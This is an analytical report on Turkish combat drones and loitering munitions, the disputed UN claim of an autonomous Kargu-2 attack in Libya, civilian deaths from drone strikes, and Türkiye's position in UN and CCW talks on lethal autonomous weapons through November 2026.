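In October 2023, Colonel Volodymyr Valiukh of Ukrainian military intelligence said of the TB2 drones that it was "hard to find situations where to use them". The last TB2 flight he had seen lasted 30 minutes, although the drone can stay up for 27 hours. Baykar's chief executive, Haluk Bayraktar, replied that TB2s were flying daily to track targets and attacked only when a gap opened in Russian defences. Company logs supported him on the number of reconnaissance flights, according to Defense News' *Are the once vaunted Bayraktar drones losing their shine in Ukraine* (2023). Both accounts describe a strike aircraft that was by then used mostly for reconnaissance. Ukraine meanwhile turned to millions of FPV drones that cost a few hundred dollars each.

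Ukraine resumed TB2 strikes in 2025. In June, its navy released video of an attack on a Russian landing craft near Kherson, and strikes on small boats followed in August and September. TWZ linked the drone's return to Ukraine's long campaign against Russian radars and missile batteries in Crimea and Kherson. The TB2 had better cameras by then, but its success depended mainly on the strength of Russian air defence, which is consistent with Calcara and colleagues' argument.

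### Which of the newer drones can attack by themselves?

The **Akıncı** entered service in August 2021. It has two engines, weighs up to six tonnes and carries more than 1,500 kg of payload, so it can use larger missiles than the TB2. Baykar advertises onboard AI that combines sensor data and helps the crew find targets. These functions automate part of the search, not the attack.

The **TB3** is a heavier version of the TB2 designed for the carrier TCG Anadolu, from which the navy had originally planned to fly F-35s. Yaylali (2023), in *Turkey debuts prototype TB3 UAV*, reported that the drone has six attachment points for weapons, two more than the TB2. Baykar describes its take-off and landing as fully autonomous, which has no bearing on who fires the weapons. In November 2024 a TB3 took off from the Anadolu and landed back on it, a hard control problem because the deck is short and moves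 with the sea.

TUSAŞ's **Anka-3**, a jet-powered flying wing designed to be hard to see on radar, first flew in December 2023. It is meant to enter defended airspace, where jamming may cut the link to its crew. Its designers therefore have a stronger reason to automate attacks than the TB2's designers had, but this does not show that they have done so.

Kızılelma, Baykar's uncrewed jet fighter, has gone furthest in tests. On 29 November 2025 it hit an aerial target beyond visual range for the first time, using ASELSAN's MURAD radar to track the target and a Turkish Gökdoğan missile to destroy it (Yaylali, 2025, *Turkey’s Kızılelma combat drone hits test target in all-Turkish setup*). In July 2026 the jet launched a supersonic missile at a target on the sea from more than 120 km away, according to Baykar (Hürriyet Daily News, *Bayraktar KIZILELMA completes supersonic missile firing test*).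 It has since released weapons from its internal bay, where they don't add to its radar reflection (Aviation Week, *Baykar Proves Kizilelma Payload Bay Weapons Release*). These tests show that the radar, aircraft and missiles work together. They provide little evidence about target selection, because the testers had chosen the target before take-off.

Two Kızılelmas flew in close formation under software control in December 2025. In 2026 Kızılelma also flew a series of autonomous formations with crewed M-346 jets from the Italian firm Leonardo, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Baykar ve Leonardo, insanlı ve insansız savaş uçaklarının uçuş testlerinin perde arkasını*. The flights were part of K-SWARM, a programme meant to develop joint tactics for crewed and uncrewed aircraft. To hold formation, the software must track the other aircraft and correct Kızılelma's speed and course many times a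 second, but a pilot in the lead jet could still make every decision to fire.

Flight and attack are harder to separate for **Mızrak**, a munition that Baykar introduced in 2026, because a munition's flight normally ends in the attack. Mızrak would be an autonomous weapon system if its software picked the target, but not if a person entered the target's coordinates before launch.

The same question applies to swarms and to uncrewed ground vehicles and boats. Swarm software divides positions and tasks among machines, and those tasks may include attacking or only searching. Havelsan uses the term "digital troops" for teams of small drones and ground robots, such as its armed Barkan vehicle, that work alongside soldiers. The ULAQ boat, from Ares Shipyard and Meteksan, fired a laser-guided missile under remote control in a 2021 exercise. ASELSAN's MARLIN vessel was designed for electronic warfare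 as well as for carrying weapons. Public demonstrations of these systems have mostly shown coordination and remote control.

### Selçuk Bayraktar's case for drones

Selçuk Bayraktar, Haluk's brother and President Erdoğan's son-in-law, is Baykar's chairman and chief technology officer. In May 2022 he told Reuters that the TB2 was doing what it was supposed to do in Ukraine, destroying advanced air defences, artillery and armoured vehicles. After Kızılelma's air-to-air test in November 2025, he spoke of a new era in aviation and said an uncrewed fighter had hit an aerial target with a radar-guided missile for the first time. Both statements are about what the aircraft can do, not whether software should be allowed to choose a human target.

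He also chairs the foundation behind Teknofest, a technology festival held since 2018 that draws very large crowds. In one of its contests, student teams build small aircraft that chase and lock on to one another, which trains future engineers in automatic tracking.

### Drone exports as diplomacy

Baykar has built more than 800 TB2s and 110 Akıncıs, and it counts more than 30 countries as TB2 customers. In 2021, Poland became the first NATO member other than Türkiye to buy the TB2, and Saudi Arabia ordered Akıncıs in 2023. Many buyers could not get armed American drones, or would have had to accept conditions on their use. A sale also gives Ankara influence through years of supplying training, spare parts and ammunition. Oryx calls this "Bayraktar Diplomacy", a way to gain political and military weight through small, cheap interventions.

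Ukraine buys TB2s, and Ukrainian firms supply engines for the Akıncı and Kızılelma. Baykar has also invested tens of millions of dollars in a factory near Kyiv, which Russia struck in August 2025 for the fourth time in six months. TWZ wrote that the plant was already producing TB2s, but a post quoted in the same article described it as nearly complete, so it is unclear whether it had produced any drones.

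Haluk Bayraktar said in 2022 that Baykar would never supply Russia, because the company supports Ukraine. Türkiye was less restrictive about sales to Ethiopia, which was fighting a civil war in its Tigray region. Reuters reported that Turkish defence and aviation exports to Ethiopia rose from about $235,000 in the first 11 months of 2020 to $94.6 million in the same months of 2021. American officials objected on humanitarian grounds, but the Turkish foreign ministry said Ethiopia could buy drones wherever it liked.

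### Civilian deaths

Human rights groups have since tied Turkish drones to several strikes that killed large numbers of civilians:

- **Ethiopia, 7 January 2022.** A drone bombed a school compound in Dedebit, Tigray, where displaced families were sheltering. Human Rights Watch counted at least 57 dead and identified the bomb remains as Roketsan's MAM-L.
- **Burkina Faso, August to November 2023.** Human Rights Watch found that three army drone strikes killed at least 60 civilians. Two hit crowded markets, one of them across the border in Mali, and the third hit a funeral. State media had presented the strikes as successful attacks on Islamist fighters.
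- **Somalia, 18 March 2024.** Amnesty International found that two strikes on a farm in Lower Shabelle killed 23 civilians, 14 of them children, and it identified MAM-L fragments. The Somali government said that the operation had killed more than 30 al-Shabaab militants. Amnesty wrote to both Somalia and Türkiye, and neither had replied when it published its findings in May 2024.

The investigators relied on interviews with survivors, satellite images, videos and photographs of weapon fragments. These are good evidence of who died and which bomb killed them, but weaker evidence of what the operators saw on their screens and what intelligence they had. Those details would help show whether the operators mistook civilians for fighters or ignored the risk.

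The investigations attribute these strikes to human decisions, and none found that software had selected the victims. The drones' cameras and guided bombs let crews hit the place they aimed at, but the crews could still be wrong about who was there.

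## Did a Turkish drone attack people on its own in Libya, and what rules does Türkiye accept?

Nobody has shown that a Turkish drone attacked people on its own in Libya. In 2021 a UN panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, among the weapons used to hunt retreating fighters there. The panel did not establish that the drone picked its own targets or that it killed anyone. STM, not ASELSAN, makes the Kargu-2. Türkiye accepts that existing law covers autonomous weapons but opposes a new treaty on them. It abstained on the General Assembly's resolutions about these weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

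### What the UN panel wrote

STM's Kargu-2 is a quadcopter loitering munition. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself with a camera and image-recognition software. STM's other loitering munitions are the Alpagu, a small fixed-wing model that soldiers launch from a tube, and the larger Alpagut, a joint project with Roketsan.

On 27 March 2020, Libya's Tripoli government announced an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, commander of the Libyan National Army. A year later, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the country's arms embargo, covered the fighting in a 548-page report. The claim that killer robots were used in Libya rests mainly on two sentences in paragraph 63 of the report. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints them as part of a legal teaching case.

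The panel wrote that armed drones or lethal autonomous weapons systems "such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating fighters. It added that the autonomous systems were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

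This wording does not attribute any particular attack to a Kargu-2, because the first sentence contains an "or". The second sentence describes how the weapons were programmed, and a munition that can work without a data link may still have had one when it struck. Even in an attack without a link, a person may have chosen the target. For example, an operator could mark a truck, lose the signal and leave the software to finish the dive.

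The word "find" best supports the stronger reading because it suggests that the weapon looks for a target after launch. But the panel did not explain how it knew this. Paragraph 63 gives no place or date for a Kargu-2 strike and no number of drones. It mentions no flight log, recovered software or witness to an autonomous attack. The panel refers to an annex on the Kargu-2, but even a well-documented wreck would show only that the model was in Libya, not which mode it was in. The panel was monitoring an embargo, so its main concern was whether the weapon was there.

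The evidence on deaths is even weaker. In the next paragraph of its report, the panel wrote of "significant casualties", and James Vincent of The Verge, whose 2021 article Rešlová also reprints, took this to mean casualties among Haftar's forces. In the report, the phrase follows a mention of Pantsir air defence systems and seems to refer to them. The Tripoli side was also firing howitzers and rockets with extended-range precision munitions in the same offensive, so it would be hard to attribute any death to a particular weapon. The only ASELSAN product in paragraph 63 is the KORAL jammer, which the panel credited with neutralising Haftar's drones.

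### From a paragraph to a headline

The report attracted wide attention only in late May and early June 2021. One headline read "The Age of Autonomous Killer Robots May Already Be Here". Most outlets wrote only that such an attack "may" have happened, but a reader could easily conclude that the UN had confirmed the first attack on people by an autonomous drone.

Specialists disagreed about how much to infer from the panel's text. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, told The Verge that it "heavily implies" that machine learning guided the attacks. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but said that "we don't necessarily know if it was". McDonald's position fits the text better. Kallenborn also said that the "Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually", so investigators would need the drone's software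 or its records to tell the difference.

An autonomous attack in Libya would also probably not have been the first. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the 1980s, can circle for up to nine hours and dive onto any air defence radar it detects, without a person choosing which one. The Kargu-2 would differ in how it recognises a target. A radar gives off a distinctive signal that civilians do not, whereas an image classifier has to tell a soldier from a civilian by appearance. Kallenborn warned that such software can make gross errors after tiny changes to an image.

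### What STM has claimed

STM has described the drone inconsistently. In its marketing, STM said the Kargu-2 used onboard machine-learning algorithms to respond to fixed or moving targets, and gave "vehicle, person etc." as examples. In 2020 Murat İkinci, then the company's chief executive, said its Kargu drones had facial recognition, which would imply a search for particular individuals.

After the headlines, STM presented the weapon differently. Özgür Güleryüz, who had succeeded İkinci, told Nikkei Asia in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. He said its autonomy was mainly for navigation and telling objects apart.

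Both accounts can be true if the software recognises people and vehicles and then waits for approval. That fits less well with the panel's phrase "fire, forget and find", unless the panel took its description from STM's advertising or the operator gives approval before launch. Both accounts also served the company's interests, since İkinci was promoting a product and Güleryüz was defending that product's reputation after reports that it might have killed people without orders. STM has not published a test that would show which description is correct.

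Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argued in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that whether the drone could comply with the law of war was a more important question than whether it was the first robot to kill. Retreating soldiers are lawful targets, but soldiers who are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight are not. A camera might detect that one man has dropped his rifle but could easily miss that another is unconscious or too badly injured to let go of his. Fighters and civilians are also hard to tell apart in a civil war, where many fighters wear civilian clothes and a farmer may carry a gun to protect his land.

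Nasu thought a commander could avoid most of these problems by using the drone only where civilians were unlikely to be. This would reduce the risk to civilians but would not protect wounded or surrendering fighters. Nasu himself wrote that a commander who knew a weapon could not spare such fighters might in effect be ordering that no prisoners be taken, which is a war crime.

### Is the Kargu-2 an autonomous weapon under the Geneva text?

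States discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 members that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. It works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) spent 30 days over three years on a text about autonomous weapons and adopted it on 4 September 2026. The text includes a "working characterization" of what counts as an autonomous weapon.

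Earlier that day, before the group adopted the text by consensus, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, stated for the record how members understood this passage. According to the United Nations' unofficial, software-generated transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them. The definition therefore depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose or main function. The group had considered proposals to define systems by purpose or main function but had not adopted them.

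He also said that a system meets the characterization if the people planning an attack give it only a category of target and its software decides which objects in that category to attack. If the planners have picked out a specific group, such as one particular military formation, they have made the choice themselves.

On this reading, the Kargu-2 as STM first advertised it is an autonomous weapon system, because it can search an area for "vehicles" or "persons" and attack those it finds, which means choosing targets within a category. It would still be one when an operator flew it by hand, because it would keep that capability. Which mode Tripoli's forces used in March 2020 would therefore not affect how the drone is classified, although it would still matter for deciding who was responsible for a death. The Harpy would probably qualify too, since it chooses among radars.

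If Güleryüz was right that the drone cannot attack until an operator approves the target, it does not meet the characterization. A drone is harder to classify if it has the software to attack without approval but that software is locked. The chair's emphasis on capability suggests that a lock the user can remove should not exclude the drone, but he did not address the point. The text creates no ban, so meeting the characterization does not make a weapon unlawful.

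### How Türkiye has voted

Since 2023 the UN General Assembly has passed a yearly resolution on lethal autonomous weapons. These resolutions do not bind states, but they show governments' positions on the issue.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Türkiye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Abstained |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Abstained |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Abstained |
| 2026 (committee stage) | 163 | – | – | Unconfirmed |

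The tallies for the first three years come from the UN General Assembly's official records, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023, 2024 and 2025). Human Rights Watch (2024) listed Türkiye among the states that abstained in 2023 and among those investing heavily in military AI. The 2024 record directly shows that Türkiye abstained that year, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* confirms that it abstained in 2025. The 2026 figure comes from *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

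Türkiye has become more isolated in this position. Six NATO members abstained in 2024: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Türkiye. In 2025 only Poland and Türkiye did, while the United States switched from voting for the resolution to voting against it. Only China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained in all three years.

The wording of the resolutions probably explains part of this. In 2025 the Assembly asked CCW members to finish their text "with a view to future negotiations", and Türkiye does not want the text to lead to a treaty. It also prefers to keep the subject in Geneva, where it has a veto. Türkiye (2024) called the CCW "the right forum" in a paper for the treaty's members, and mentioned that it had hosted a regional workshop on responsible military AI in Istanbul.

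### What Türkiye means by human control

In October 2025 Türkiye told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it was committed to "meaningful human control", ethical safeguards and international law in all uses of AI, including military ones. Campaigners for a treaty use the same phrase. Türkiye did not say how much control a person must have, or at what point in an attack.

It was more specific on 4 September 2026, when its delegate explained to the GGE the terms on which Türkiye would join the consensus. The United Nations transcript records several conditions:

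- **No treaty.** The group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument or the basis for one.
- **No new duties.** Where the text says that states "must" do something, this only restates obligations that a state already has. Türkiye did not accept that the wording reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.
- **No constant supervision.** References to control and human judgment do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Autonomous functions may operate within limits that a person authorised beforehand, including for navigation and self-protection.
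- **Protection for industry.** States remain free to pursue legitimate research, development and production, and need not share source code, training data or proprietary technology.

The two statements do not directly contradict each other, because a person can exercise meaningful control before launch by setting the area, the duration and the type of target. But the second makes the first much weaker than it sounds. If prior authorisation is enough for an attack, an officer could send a Kargu-2 to look for vehicles in a given valley and count as being in control, even though nobody would look at the vehicle before the drone struck it. Türkiye gave navigation and self-protection as examples and did not say whether prior authorisation would also be enough for attacks on people.

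Türkiye gave two main reasons for its stance. First, it argued that discussions are most productive in the CCW by consensus, and that the text should record where states already agree. Second, it did not want a text on autonomous weapons to indirectly impose a duty from Additional Protocol I, which it has not joined. This 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether each new weapon would break international law. Türkiye's delegate did not cite drone exports, but the condition on research and source code plainly protects firms such as Baykar, STM and ASELSAN.

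### Are there limits in Turkish policy?

If international rules only repeat what each state has already accepted, national rules matter more. Türkiye has not published any that limit autonomy in weapons. Its National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021–2025 is a civilian plan for skills, research, data and the economy. It does not set out how much autonomy a weapon may have, and no later strategy or military directive is publicly known to do so. In the United States, by contrast, a published Pentagon directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous systems before the military develops or fields them.

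The Turkish armed forces may have classified rules of this kind. If they have checked the Kargu-2 against international law, they have not released the result. STM, the manufacturer, publishes studies of defence technology through its research centre, STM ThinkTech, but these cannot bind the army that buys its drones.

### The case for a treaty

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, set out the main argument for new rules in a 2021 statement that Rešlová includes in the case. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. The software reacts to whatever matches a general profile. This makes the effects hard to foresee, but the people who plan an attack are legally expected to foresee them.

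The ICRC therefore proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would limit the targets, area and duration of other autonomous weapons, and require that a person be able to step in and switch them off. Under these rules, an autonomous Kargu-2 aimed at fighters would be illegal. ASELSAN's MİĞFER, which shoots at drones over a short distance, could probably remain in use under supervision.

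More than 100 countries think a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions is necessary, according to Human Rights Watch. Several argued for one a week after the GGE finished, in preparatory talks transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria said that without common rules each state would interpret the law in its own way, and that more discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. Mexico argued that technology was moving too fast for another round of talks.

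Russia sees no need for new restrictions, arguing that existing law applies and that states should decide for themselves how to control their weapons. Nasu similarly argued in 2021 that the law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians and holds commanders responsible for the weapons they use. Singapore sympathised with binding rules but said that a treaty would achieve little if the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons stayed out.

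Singapore's point is serious, given how the United States and Russia have voted. But the Libyan case shows a weakness in relying on existing law alone. The duty to spare civilians and surrendering soldiers already applied in 2020, but no outsider could establish who or what had chosen the targets. Mandatory records of each attack would help. Earlier drafts of the GGE text referred to the "traceability" of a weapon's use, and Brazil complained that the final version had dropped those references, along with the ones to reliability and predictability. A treaty that didn't require such records would leave investigators with the same problem. Türkiye's refusal to share source code or training data would make their work harder still, unless a neutral body could inspect them in confidence.

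### What the CCW decided in November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged members to move towards negotiating binding rules with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*. A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

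According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, negotiators first replaced the proposed protocol with an instrument that would have both binding and non-binding parts. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, the draft commitment was only to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. An hour and a half later, members dropped both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

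Løvold sympathises with the states that wanted a treaty, but news agencies reported much the same result. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gave a 2028 target date for the new rules and blamed the weak outcome on Russian opposition. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also named the United States, and said the agreement left open whether future measures would be binding.

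Løvold does not mention Türkiye, and the final bargaining took place in private, so Türkiye's part in the outcome is unclear. Türkiye got most of what it had asked for in September. The work stays in the CCW, every member keeps a veto, and nothing yet binds Turkish manufacturers. But members may still turn the instrument into a binding protocol, which Türkiye has said it does not want.
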